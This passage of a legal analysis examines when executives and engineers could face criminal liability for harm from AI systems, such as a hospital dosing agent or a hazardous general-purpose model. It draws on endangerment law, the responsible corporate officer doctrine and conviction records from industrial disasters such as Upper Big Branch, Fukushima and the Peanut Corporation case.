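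Courts and juries have not always treated the most senior person as the most guilty, or junior staff as innocent. In *Commonwealth v. Welansky*, the jury acquitted two men who had taken over some of the owner's duties while he was ill, probably because the owner had created the dangerous system. But the foreman at Film Recovery received the same prison sentence as its president. The engineer who deleted the limit could face a manslaughter charge if they had seen the test results and knew that nothing had replaced it.

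Prosecutors could bring endangerment charges for patients who received a dangerous dose and recovered. In the Film Recovery case, prosecutors brought separate charges for workers who had not died. They could charge the chief executive even if a nurse noticed the missing limit before anyone was hurt, as long as the agent was already controlling patients' pumps.

### When a safety report records a dangerous capability

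Reckless endangerment is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can help people without scientific training make a nerve agent. The company records this in the model's system card, a report on capabilities and hazards that developers publish with a new model. It then adds filters that block most such requests and releases the model, and nobody uses it to make a nerve agent.

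The first difficulty is identifying who was in danger. Patients on a pump are a definite group, but a nerve agent's victims could be anyone. The Code's phrase "another person" does not obviously require prosecutors to name a specific person, and someone who fires a gun into a crowd endangers people he has never met. Still, the danger has to be real. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania court held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone was not endangerment. A developer could argue that a dangerous model behind effective filters is like an unloaded gun, and the developer's tests of those filters would be central to the trial.

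The probability of harm depends on a chain of events. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of the model's users want to make a nerve agent, the filters stop 95% of them, and 1 in 50 of those who get through can carry out an attack. The chance of an attack is about 1 in 100. The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk, but it refers to the risk's "nature and degree", which suggests that severity matters as well as likelihood. If an attack would kill 500 people, the expected number of deaths is 5, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that risk substantial. The defence would reply that by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. It could also argue that only the additional danger counts, so an attacker who could have succeeded with a textbook or a rival's model should be excluded.

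A jury would then have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk. The developer could point to scientific research, medical advice and everyday usefulness, which may be worth a great deal. But the prosecutor could ask what the company gained by releasing the model on that date with those filters, and should not have to prove that the world would be better off without it. If two more months of work would have removed most of the danger, the only relevant benefit is having the model two months sooner. If no known safeguard would have helped, the jury would have to weigh the model's whole value against a possible massacre, and in a close case twelve jurors seem unlikely to agree beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk was unjustified.

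Misuse further complicates a prosecution, because the attacker would be a criminal making their own choice. Moriarty considered using endangerment charges to punish someone who recklessly helps another person behave recklessly, because it can be hard to prove that the helper caused the final harm. If somebody did die, a developer charged with manslaughter might rely on a rule like Hawaii's, under which a defendant can escape liability for a result that depends too much on another person's act. That argument does not always succeed. In *People v. Li* (2019), New York's highest court upheld the manslaughter convictions of a doctor whose patients had died from overdoses of drugs he prescribed. However, he knew much more about those patients than a developer knows about most of its users.

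The Code also makes it an offence to recklessly risk a catastrophe by fire, explosives, poison gas or other means of causing widespread injury or damage. A prosecutor could argue that a sufficiently dangerous model counts as one of these means, though the drafters were plainly thinking of physical hazards. Endangerment does not apply if the danger is only to computers and data, so prosecutors would have to rely on federal computer crime law in those cases.

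### Safety documents as evidence

A written warning can prove that an executive was aware of a danger only if the prosecutor can show that she read it or otherwise learned its contents. Publishing a system card on the company's website would not be enough by itself. Emails, minutes of the release meeting and her comments on a draft would be much better evidence. American hearsay rules would not usually exclude a warning memo offered only to show that she had received the warning. If she had sought legal advice on the release, however, the company might be able to withhold those communications.

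The specificity of the warning also matters. A system card that lists dozens of remote hazards might show only a general awareness that AI can be dangerous, like the awareness of "undifferentiated" risk in *Warner-Lambert*. A test result that closely matches the fatal accident is far more damaging, as is a memo that explains how people could die and what would prevent it.

Many developers also set risk thresholds, which are capability levels that trigger extra safeguards under company policy. If a model crossed one and an executive waived the safeguards, a prosecutor would cite the policy as the company's own view of what reasonable care required. In *Commonwealth v. Welansky*, the city had approved building plans for the club that included fire doors, but Welansky never installed them. The court said that this violation could not prove recklessness on its own, but the jury could consider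 it with the other evidence. A voluntary company policy deserves no more weight than those plans, and perhaps less.

The same documents can help the defence. Extensive testing, outside reviews and a gradual release suggest the executive took the danger seriously. If the tests convinced her that the filters had reduced the risk to almost nothing, she did not consciously disregard a substantial risk under the Code, even if her belief was unreasonable. She might still be negligent. In Massachusetts, by contrast, a person can be reckless even if he thought he was being careful.

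Partial precautions are harder to interpret. The managers at the gum factory had discussed several solutions and started on one. This showed that they were trying to reduce the danger, but also that they had known about it for months while production continued. The court never decided whether their response was a gross deviation from reasonable care, because it dismissed the case over the explosion's trigger. If an AI company released a model halfway through fixing a known fault, the unfinished fix would likewise be evidence both that the company was trying to reduce the danger and that it knew about it.

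As with *Rose* in England, a developer that never tests its model may be harder to prosecute than one that does, because endangerment under both the Model Penal Code and New York law requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a known risk. If somebody dies, negligent homicide partly closes this gap by covering executives who should have known about the danger. The Code has no equivalent negligence offence for a release that harms nobody.

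## When can executives be convicted of what they did not know about?

An American executive can sometimes be guilty of a federal crime that she did not know about and took no part in. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which applies to certain public safety laws, a prosecutor must prove that the company broke the law, that the executive had the power to prevent or correct the violation, and that she failed to do so. Judges developed the doctrine in cases about contaminated food and mislabelled drugs. It also covers medical devices, including software, so it could apply to the chief executive in the hospital example even if she saw only a green tick.

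### Crimes without a guilty mind

The doctrine grew out of public welfare offences. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, legislatures began to drop the requirement of a guilty mind for some regulatory crimes in the nineteenth century, because industry was causing more harm than claims for damages could remedy. At first they did this for only a small group of crimes, such as selling impure food or breaking building codes.

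In *United States v. Balint* (1922), prosecutors accused the defendants of selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the order form that federal law required. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendants knew they were selling drugs, but not that they knew the drugs were narcotics under that law. People who sell drugs should expect strict regulation, and it is up to them to find out whether it applies.

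Thirty years later the Court refused to extend this reasoning to theft. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector had taken spent bomb casings worth $84 from a government bombing range. He had loaded them in broad daylight and told investigators that he thought they were abandoned. The Court reversed his conviction, holding that Congress does not make theft a strict liability offence merely by leaving intent out of the statute. Theft is an old crime and a conviction for it is a disgrace, whereas public welfare offences usually carry small penalties and do little damage to a person's reputation.

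The type of hazard also matters. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), federal agents found a rifle that somebody had modified to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. The owner said it had never fired automatically for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could. The Court had been stricter about hand grenades in an earlier case, but it reasoned that Americans have long owned guns lawfully, so owning one does not alert a person to strict regulation in the same way. The ten-year maximum sentence also suggested that Congress had not meant to punish people who did not know what their guns could do.

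These limits are not fixed rules. The offence in *Balint* carried a substantial penalty of up to five years in prison, and the Court in *Staples* declined to set out comprehensive criteria. Even a public welfare offence usually requires some knowledge. For example, a person who ships acid but honestly believes it is distilled water would not be guilty of breaking the rules on shipping acid.

### The officer's duty

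Public welfare offences raise a further problem when a company commits them, because the person who ships bad drugs, for example, rarely runs the business. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were misbranded, which usually means the label was false or inadequate, and one was adulterated, which covers contamination and various other defects. The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Joseph Dotterweich, its president and general manager.

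The Court upheld his conviction five to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, so everyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty of the offence. He admitted that this could be hard on someone who had no idea anything was wrong, but said Congress had preferred to put the hardship on people who could at least find out what the rules were, rather than on a public that could not protect itself. He refused to define who had a responsible share and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

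Justice Murphy objected that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown Dotterweich knew about the shipments. He also pointed out that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applied to "any person" and did not mention corporate officers. His reading seems at least as natural as Frankfurter's, but Congress has not adopted it despite having chances to. In 1948 the Senate passed an amendment that would have required wilfulness or gross negligence, but the final bill left it out.

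*United States v. Park* (1975) is the leading case on what an officer must do. John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, and the agency wrote to him again in January 1972. Park consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. When inspectors came back in March, conditions had improved but rodents were still contaminating some of the food.

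Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had delegated sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. His lawyer asked the jurors what the head of such a large company could do except hire people he trusted. But on cross-examination Park admitted that largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. The first letter had therefore warned him that his system of delegation was not working. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

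The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Chief Justice Burger held that officers must look for and correct violations, and must also set up measures to prevent them. The prosecution can ordinarily establish its case by proving that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. His job title alone is not enough.

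An officer can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. The Act requires officers to do everything short of the "objectively impossible". Burger observed that even if Park could not have supervised 874 shops, he could have kept rodents out of 16 warehouses. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), an officer of a food warehouse blamed a mouse infestation on the ploughing of a nearby field and on a janitor who had ignored instructions. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both excuses because he should have anticipated such problems, including the failings of his own staff.

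It remains unclear whether *Park* created strict liability or a demanding form of negligence. Justice Stewart thought the majority had described negligence, and he agreed with that standard. He dissented because the trial judge had never explained it to the jury. The judge had told jurors only that Park must have a "responsible relation" to the situation, which Stewart thought amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if he was guilty.

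### From fines to prison

Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison, but several later defendants did.

| Defendants | The company's violation | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dotterweich | Shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs | $1,500 in fines and 60 days' probation |
| Park | Storing food among rodents | $250 in fines |
| Three Purdue Frederick executives, 2007 | Misbranding the painkiller OxyContin | Probation and community service |
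| Marc Hermelin, a drug company executive, 2011 | Selling drugs that contained too much morphine | 17 days in jail |
| Four Synthes executives, 2011 | Running illegal trials of a bone cement | Between 5 and 9 months in prison |
| Jack and Peter DeCoster, 2015 | Selling eggs contaminated with salmonella | 3 months in prison and $100,000 fines each |

Purdue Frederick admitted that some of its staff had misled doctors about how addictive OxyContin was. Its chief executive, its chief lawyer and a former medical director pleaded guilty as responsible officers, without admitting that they knew. They paid $34.5 million between them. The government then barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, which made them almost unemployable in the drug industry. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could bar them because their offence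 was related to the company's fraud. But the court sent the case back because officials had not properly explained why the ban should last so long.

The Synthes case is closer to the hospital example because it involved a medical device, a bone cement. Synthes and its subsidiary Norian had surgeons test the cement on patients' spines without the FDA's permission, and several patients died. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2017) quotes the trial judge's finding that one of the executives was not an "unaware corporate executive" and had knowingly helped to carry out the trials. The offence he was charged with did not require knowledge, but the judge relied on his knowledge in sentencing him to nine months in prison.

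Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, which kept about 5 million hens in Iowa, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the company's barns and birds found salmonella increasingly often from 2006, but it tested its eggs only once before July 2010. That year an estimated 56,000 people fell ill. According to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also bribed an inspector and falsified safety records. The DeCosters pleaded guilty on the agreed basis that they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

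Jail sentences under this doctrine are very rare. According to the Department of Justice, when the DeCosters asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, they could cite only two other recent prosecutions that had ended in jail, Hermelin and Synthes. Including the DeCosters, those cases involved seven people from three companies. Most prosecutions under the doctrine have ended in fines or probation. The much longer sentences in the Peanut Corporation case were for offences that required knowledge.

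Official policy has moved both toward and away from prosecuting executives who did not know of a violation. Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied* notes that the FDA removed from its procedures manual a requirement that executives know of a violation and take part in it before the agency pursues them. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged criminal enforcement of strict liability regulatory offences and told agencies to consider civil remedies instead. The order does not change the Act, and a later president could revoke the order.

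### The objection to imprisonment

The DeCosters argued that a prison sentence of any length would violate their Fifth Amendment right to due process because they had not personally done anything wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported them, arguing that the Supreme Court had allowed fines in such cases but had never approved imprisonment. A 1999 ruling by another federal appeals court also gave the DeCosters some support. That case concerned a city ordinance that made the owners of adult entertainment venues guilty of their employees' offences, and the court held that prison requires "some form of personal blameworthiness more than a 'responsible relation'".

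The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences two to one. Judge Murphy reasoned that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for what their employees had done. They knew or should have known that conditions in the barns were dangerous and that the eggs needed testing. They also knew how to deal with salmonella, because they had eliminated it from their farms in Maine by following experts' advice. She added that due process allows an offence without a guilty mind if the penalty is relatively small, the conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation and Congress intended the result. The three-month sentences met the first condition, and the convictions met the second because they were for misdemeanours rather than felonies.

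Judge Gruender agreed with the result but thought that, under *Park*, an officer can be convicted over a subordinate's violation only if the officer was negligent. Judge Beam dissented, stressing that the government had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated, and that no law had required the company to test them until July 2010. The full court declined to rehear the case, although three judges wanted to, and the Supreme Court refused to hear it in 2017.

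Gruender's reading is the most convincing. It fits *Park*'s language about care and neglect, and it avoids imprisoning people who did nothing wrong. But he wrote only for himself, so other courts do not have to follow it. Courts have not properly tested whether a judge could imprison an executive who took every reasonable precaution. Even the government's lawyer in *Park* acknowledged that a prison sentence for Park might have raised more serious due process problems.

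In practice, fault tends to matter more at sentencing than at trial. This helps the prosecutor, because a judge can generally base a sentence on facts found more likely true than not. The DeCosters agreed to that standard as part of their pleas.

The point about reputation is weaker for people who make medical products. Murphy noted that nothing in the record showed that the DeCosters, who were egg farmers, would face further civil sanctions. The Purdue executives faced a sanction that could end a career, and the head of an AI company that depended on hospitals might face it too. She would have a better argument than the DeCosters that her conviction was more than a minor regulatory matter.

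### The hospital example as a device case

Software is a medical device under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients. Congress excluded some software in 2016, including certain tools that advise doctors and let them check the reasons for the advice. The hospital agent acts on its own instead of advising anyone, so it almost certainly counts as a device.

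The prosecutor would first have to show that the company violated the Act. Section 331(a) prohibits introducing an adulterated or misbranded device into interstate commerce, or causing someone else to do so. The simplest case would rest on the missing dose limit. Suppose the FDA had cleared the agent for sale with the limit in place. Companies must generally notify the FDA before they market a change that could significantly affect a device's safety, and removing a dose limit is plainly such a change. If the company did not notify the FDA, the new version was misbranded, even if it never hurt anyone.

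The prosecutor could allege other violations, but these are more open to dispute. A device is misbranded if it is dangerous to health when used as the label suggests, and the prosecutor could cite the dangerous doses in testing. The defence would reply that every infusion pump carries some risk. A device is also adulterated if the manufacturer broke the FDA's quality rules, for example by failing to check properly that a design change was safe. The prosecutor must still prove that the company broke the law, even though the doctrine removes the need to prove what the executive knew. If the FDA had seen the test results and cleared the agent without a limit, and the company had followed the quality rules, there might be no violation.

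If there was a violation, the chief executive is at serious risk of conviction, because she approved the release and could have refused. Her reliance on the green tick is much like Park's reliance on subordinates he thought dependable, and *Starr* suggests that she should have planned for her own subordinates failing. *Rose* and *Kuddus* might protect her from a manslaughter conviction in England, but under *Park* prosecutors could base their case on her failure to ask.

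Park, however, had received a warning letter. If the chief executive had no reason to doubt her staff, she could rely on Gruender's view and argue that she was not negligent. The jury would want to know whether she had ever asked if the FDA had cleared the version she was releasing. The question is so basic that failing to ask it looks negligent, unless someone had lied to her about the answer.

She might also claim that she was powerless because nobody can predict everything an AI system will do. This defence should fail because the company's offence would be putting an illegal device on the market, not administering two particular doses. She could have prevented that offence by keeping the agent off the market until the company had permission to sell it.

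A safety lead who could only write memos had no power to prevent the release and should be safe from a *Park* prosecution. One who could veto the release would be at risk, even if they had not seen the results. This is awkward, because giving safety staff real authority also exposes them to prosecution. If the chief executive overruled the veto, the safety lead could fairly say they had been powerless.

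The engineer may be strictly liable even under Gruender's view. He would require negligence before convicting an officer of a subordinate's violation, but he accepted strict liability for people who personally take part in one. The engineer helped make the product illegal by deleting the limit, but it is uncertain whether that is a "responsible share" in marketing it, especially if the engineer had no say in the release. Frankfurter trusted prosecutors not to charge people like this, which gives the engineer little assurance.

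Under section 333, a first offence carries up to a year in prison and a fine that is normally capped at $100,000, or $250,000 if the offence results in death. A prosecutor might charge each shipment as a separate offence. The maximum prison term rises to three years if the defendant has a previous conviction under the Act or intended to defraud or mislead. An executive who hid the three dangerous doses from the FDA or the hospitals could therefore face a felony charge, though the prosecutor would have to prove her intent.

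The Act applies less clearly when a company decides to leave the agent running. Section 331(a) covers introducing a product into commerce, and a court would have to decide whether that includes software the company keeps running on its own servers. A court could more easily treat sending hospitals a new version as a fresh introduction. The company must also report deaths that its device may have caused, usually within 30 days, and failing to report is a separate offence. A company that tested an agent on real patients without the necessary permission, and called it a pilot, would be repeating what Synthes did.

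### A general-purpose model

The doctrine is much less useful against the developer of a general-purpose model. Such a model is not a medical device merely because people ask it about their medicines, because that depends on the use its maker intends. The FDA exempts makers of general-purpose laboratory equipment from its registration rules if they do not promote it for medical uses. If a hospital supplier built the pump agent on another company's model, the supplier's executives would be the natural defendants. The model's developer would take on more risk if it advertised the model to hospitals for controlling drug doses.

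Outside medicine, prosecutors would first have to find an offence that applies. Slabe argues that no crime squarely fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and he proposes a new corporate offence modelled partly on *Park*. The main federal hacking offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and being a responsible officer is not enough to prove that. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned a company president's conviction for a hazardous waste offence that required knowledge, because the trial judge had let the jury treat the president's position and his awareness of earlier illegal shipments as a substitute for knowledge.

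Some environmental laws provide a better basis. The Department of Justice lists hazardous waste, securities and competition law among the areas where courts have drawn on *Dotterweich*, and the Clean Water Act expressly covers responsible corporate officers and punishes negligent pollution. Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and poisons a river. The plant's managers could be guilty if they negligently let the agent control the valves. The AI developer's executives would normally have no authority over the plant, so it would be hard to call them responsible for its discharges.

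Congress could close this gap by making it a crime to release a frontier model without specified safety tests. If the statute did not mention a mental state, a court would have to decide whether the crime was a public welfare offence. A frontier developer would have trouble claiming that it did not expect regulation, particularly if its own safety policy described the model as potentially catastrophic, and in that respect the model is more like a grenade than a rifle. That comparison would be less fair to a small firm that adapted an ordinary model for office work, because millions of people use such software lawfully. A maximum sentence of one year in prison would fit the older public welfare cases. If the maximum were ten years, a court following *Staples* would probably require proof that the defendant knew the tests had not been done.

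## How often are executives convicted after industrial and product disasters?

Courts rarely convict executives after people die in an industrial accident or from a dangerous product, and most of those they do convict run small firms. Nobody seems to have counted such convictions across all kinds of disaster. The best figures cover workplace deaths in the United States and Britain, and some are more than twenty years old.

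### Deaths at work

An American employer commits a federal crime if its wilful violation of a safety rule kills a worker. EHS Today's *Justice Dept. Drops Most Criminal OSHA Referrals* (2004) cites a New York Times count of 1,242 such cases between 1982 and 2002. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rules, said it had referred 119 of them to the Department of Justice, which is nearly 10%, though the Times put the share at 7%. Federal prosecutors declined 57% of the referrals, and only nine cases, fewer than 1 in 100 of the 1,242, ended with somebody in prison.

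Frontline's *Criminal Prosecutions of Workplace Fatalities* describes the eight cases that had led to prison in OSHA's first 32 years. In seven of them, the people who went to prison owned the firm. Nobody received more than six months. Three of the cases were based on lies or bribes rather than on the safety violation. In one of these, a steel company's safety director, regional manager and foreman went to prison for making false statements to investigators after a worker fell from a roof.

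British prosecutors are also cautious about charging individuals with homicide. *An empirical and theoretical analysis of the investigation and punishment processes* (Özdemir, 2023) examined 759 work-related deaths in the UK between 2008 and 2016. About 46% led to punishment under health and safety law, and 31.4% led to no prosecution or no punishment. Prosecutors charged gross negligence manslaughter in only 13 cases (1.7%).

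Many manslaughter charges against individuals fail or are dropped. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017) lists the first 25 companies convicted of corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors charged individuals with gross negligence manslaughter in 13 of those cases but won a conviction against a director in only two. They succeeded more often with lesser charges, winning a conviction against a director for a safety offence in 10 of the 25 cases.

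Plea bargaining is one reason executives escape conviction. At Lion Steel, where a worker fell through a roof, the judge threw out some of the charges against three directors. The company then pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter, and prosecutors dropped the remaining charges against the directors. Such bargains create a conflict of interest, because the directors who decide how the company pleads may be the ones who escape trial.

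Even the official records are unreliable. In *Deadly oversight*, Holder (2024) searched the British safety regulator's database and found nine cases in which someone had gone to prison. The database omitted the prison sentences in the Greenfeeds case, in which two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed and one of the owners received 13 years for manslaughter. Holder campaigned for tougher laws, but this omission is easy to verify and suggests that the true number is higher.

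These counts mostly leave out customers, passengers and neighbours, the people an unsafe AI system might be most likely to harm. The American figures also exclude state prosecutions such as the Film Recovery case. A low conviction rate does not prove that guilty executives escaped conviction, because many fatal accidents involve no crime. That explanation is weaker for the 1,242 American cases, because all of them involved wilful violations.

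In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, the legal scholar Brandon Garrett reports that prosecutors charged no individual in connection with 201 of 303 agreements to postpone or abandon a case against a company. Those agreements cover all kinds of corporate crime, so they are only loosely comparable with cases about deaths.

### Ten well-known cases

| Disaster | Deaths | Most senior person charged | Main charges | Outcome | Time to final judgment |
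|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto crash, Indiana, 1978 | 3 | Nobody; Ford stood trial | Reckless homicide | Acquitted | 1 year 7 months |
| ThyssenKrupp fire, Turin, 2007 | 7 | Harald Espenhahn, head of the Italian subsidiary | Murder, later reduced to manslaughter | 9 years 8 months in prison | 8 years 5 months |
| Peanut Corporation of America, 2008–09 | 9 | Stewart Parnell, chief executive | Fraud and food offences | 28 years in prison | About 9 years |
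| Viareggio rail explosion, 2009 | 32 | Mauro Moretti, head of the state railways | Negligently causing a rail disaster | 5 years in prison | 17 years |
| Upper Big Branch mine, West Virginia, 2010 | 29 | Don Blankenship, chief executive | Conspiracy to break safety rules; misleading investors | 1 year in prison for the safety conspiracy; acquitted of the rest | 7 years 6 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | David Rainey, a BP vice-president; over the deaths, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, BP supervisors on the rig | Rainey: obstructing Congress and false statements; Kaluza and Vidrine: manslaughter and water pollution | Rainey cleared; manslaughter charges dropped; probation for Vidrine; Kaluza acquitted | 6 years |
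| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | 44 in the criminal case | Tsunehisa Katsumata, chairman of TEPCO | Professional negligence causing death | Acquitted, but died during the final appeal | 14 years for his co-defendants |
| Volkswagen diesel fraud, exposed 2015 | None in the charges | Martin Winterkorn, chief executive | Fraud | Trial halted because of his health | No verdict |
| Grenfell Tower fire, London, 2017 | 72 | Nobody so far | Manslaughter and fraud under consideration | Prosecutors still deciding | Not reached |
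| Morandi bridge, Genoa, 2018 | 43 | Giovanni Castellucci, head of the motorway operator | Manslaughter | 12 years in prison, open to appeal | Not reached |

This table can help explain why some prosecutions succeed, but a conviction rate calculated from it would be misleading. These cases are famous because many people died, a powerful person went on trial or the verdict was surprising. Prosecutors charged at least one person in eight of the ten, which is far more often than in the counts of workplace deaths. Disasters that lead to no charges attract less attention from lawyers afterwards. Holder mentions the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. BP paid a large fine, but nobody at the top of the company faced charges.

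The Grenfell investigation has taken nine years to reach prosecutors. By October 2026, police had sent them files on 54 people and 20 organisations and asked them to consider charges. According to LBC's *More than 50 people and 20 firms could face charges*, the Crown Prosecution Service expects to decide before 14 June 2027, the tenth anniversary of the fire.

A court in Genoa gave the first verdict in the Morandi bridge case on 16 July 2026, convicting 32 of 57 defendants (The Straits Times, *Former Italian motorway boss sentenced to 12 years' jail*). Castellucci, the motorway operator's former CEO, was sentenced to 12 years and plans to appeal. Prosecutors alleged that the company put off vital maintenance while still distributing profits. Castellucci's lawyers blame a design defect in the cable that failed and argue that maintenance could not have saved the bridge. *Italian court sentences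 former CEO of highway operator to 12 years* (Pala, 2026) reports that he is already serving six years over a 2013 coach crash that killed 40 people.

### Stewart Parnell and the peanut emails

Peanut Corporation of America was a small family business that sold peanut paste and other ingredients to food manufacturers. Its products caused a salmonella outbreak that made at least 714 people ill, nine of whom died. Parnell's 28-year sentence is by far the longest in the table.

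The prosecutors had his emails, including one from 2007 in which he learned that salmonella results for a shipment were not ready and replied "just ship it", saying he could not afford to lose another customer. The company also sent customers certificates stating that batches had tested clean when they had not been tested or had tested positive for salmonella. Two former plant managers pleaded guilty and testified against him.

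The main charges against Parnell were fraud and selling contaminated food with intent to defraud, so prosecutors had to prove that he had deceived his customers. The jury did not have to decide whether he had killed anyone, and prosecutors did not have to trace a particular death to a particular batch of peanuts. Fraud also explains much of his sentence, because federal sentencing guidelines link the punishment for fraud to the money victims lose, and the judge put the losses at more than $100 million.

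The hospital example would resemble this case if the company had given hospitals a certificate that concealed the three dangerous doses. If the company had disclosed those doses, prosecutors would have no obvious fraud to charge. The case would then depend on whether releasing the agent was reckless or grossly negligent, which is a much harder question.

### Don Blankenship and the mine

Blankenship ran Massey Energy, one of the largest coal companies in the United States. Federal inspectors found 549 safety violations at its Upper Big Branch mine in 2009. In April 2010 an explosion there killed 29 miners.

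Plenty of evidence showed what Blankenship knew. He received daily reports of safety violations and frequent updates on production, and he recorded telephone calls in his office. On one recording, he said that if a miner died, an internal memo about a safety official's criticisms would be "a terrible document to be in discovery", the process by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. Prosecutors argued that he had refused to pay for enough miners and time to follow the safety rules because it was cheaper to pay the fines.

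Even so, prosecutors did not charge him with homicide. They accused him of conspiring to break mine safety rules and of misleading investors and the financial regulator about Massey's safety record. The safety conspiracy carried at most one year in prison, because Congress had made wilful violations of mine safety rules a misdemeanour. Most of the 30 years he could have faced came from the felony charges. In December 2015, the jury convicted him of the misdemeanour and acquitted him of the felonies. The judge imposed the full year and a $250,000 fine.

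A federal appeals court upheld Blankenship's conviction in 2017. It ruled that reckless disregard for the safety rules was enough to make a violation wilful, so prosecutors did not have to show that he had ordered anyone to break them. He later argued that prosecutors had withheld evidence, but the courts let the conviction stand.

The mine's head of security received three years in prison for lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed. His sentence was three times as long as the chief executive's because federal law punished obstruction much more severely than breaking mine safety rules.

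### TEPCO and the tsunami forecast

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The criminal case concerned 44 people, mostly hospital patients, who died as a result of the evacuation. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens overruled them, as Japanese law allows. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted Katsumata and two former vice-presidents of TEPCO, the plant's operator.

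Much of the trial concerned a 2002 forecast by a government body that a major tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-eastern coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used this forecast to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the reactor buildings stood on ground only 10 metres above sea level. They reported this to Sakae Muto, who soon afterwards became a vice-president. He decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the forecasting method before building new defences. The society had not finished its study when the tsunami struck.

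The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in 2019. It reasoned that only shutting down the plant would certainly have prevented the accident, and that the 2002 assessment was too unreliable to create a duty to do that. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and the other vice-president, agreeing that the assessment had not shown a realistic possibility of a tsunami higher than the site.

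In a civil case brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court found in 2022 that the same forecast was reliable enough to require action and that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the accident. It ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in 2025.

The weak point in the criminal court's reasoning is its focus on a shutdown. Closing a nuclear plant is so costly that it seems reasonable to demand strong evidence first, but waterproofing a building should require much less evidence. However, the prosecution had difficulty proving that the waterproofing would have been finished in time and would have held back the water.

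The chief executive in the hospital example would have a weaker defence than Muto. The failure had already occurred in her company's tests, and restoring a dose limit is far easier than closing a power station. The TEPCO defence would be more useful to a developer whose experts disagreed about a forecast, such as the chance that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon.

### Why the outcomes differ

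Firm size is part of the explanation, at least in Britain and America. Only one of the 25 companies on Northumbria University's list was large. A Justice Department official told EHS Today that federal workplace safety law allows prosecutors to charge only the employer. In a big company, the supervisor who broke the rule is not the employer, and the owner usually knew nothing about it. In a small firm, one person may own the business, supervise the work and give the order that leads to a death. But small firms also do a lot of dangerous work, such as roofing and digging trenches, so the pattern may partly reflect where people die. Size also does not protect executives everywhere, since Italian courts have convicted the heads of the state railways and the country's main motorway operator.

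Records help prosecutors most when they show the defendant giving an order or telling a lie, and Parnell's emails showed both. TEPCO's records showed only that executives had received a warning and asked for more research, which a court can treat as prudence or as delay. Blankenship's recordings helped to prove that he knew about the violations, but the offence was still only a misdemeanour.

Damaging documents may also never reach the jury. In the Pinto case, three teenagers died when a van hit their car from behind and the car's fuel caught fire. The judge excluded many of Ford's internal documents about the fuel tank. Because of a recent change in Indiana law, the prosecutor had to focus on whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or fix the cars in the 41 days before the crash. Ford had announced a recall two months before the crash and argued that it was moving as fast as it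 could. An AI company could make the same argument if it discovered a fault after release and was still working on a fix when somebody died.

A specific safety duty can make a prosecution easier, but only if it covers the defendant's job. Prosecutors alleged that Kaluza and Vidrine had failed to respond properly to a pressure test showing that the Deepwater Horizon well was not secure. They relied partly on a statute that punishes ship's officers and crew whose neglect causes a death. In *United States v. Kaluza* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the statute did not cover drilling supervisors. BP had already pleaded guilty to 11 counts under it. Prosecutors later dropped the remaining manslaughter charges against both men. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence. A statute that imposed safety duties on the "operator" of an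 AI system could lead to similar arguments about whether those duties applied to the engineers who built the system.

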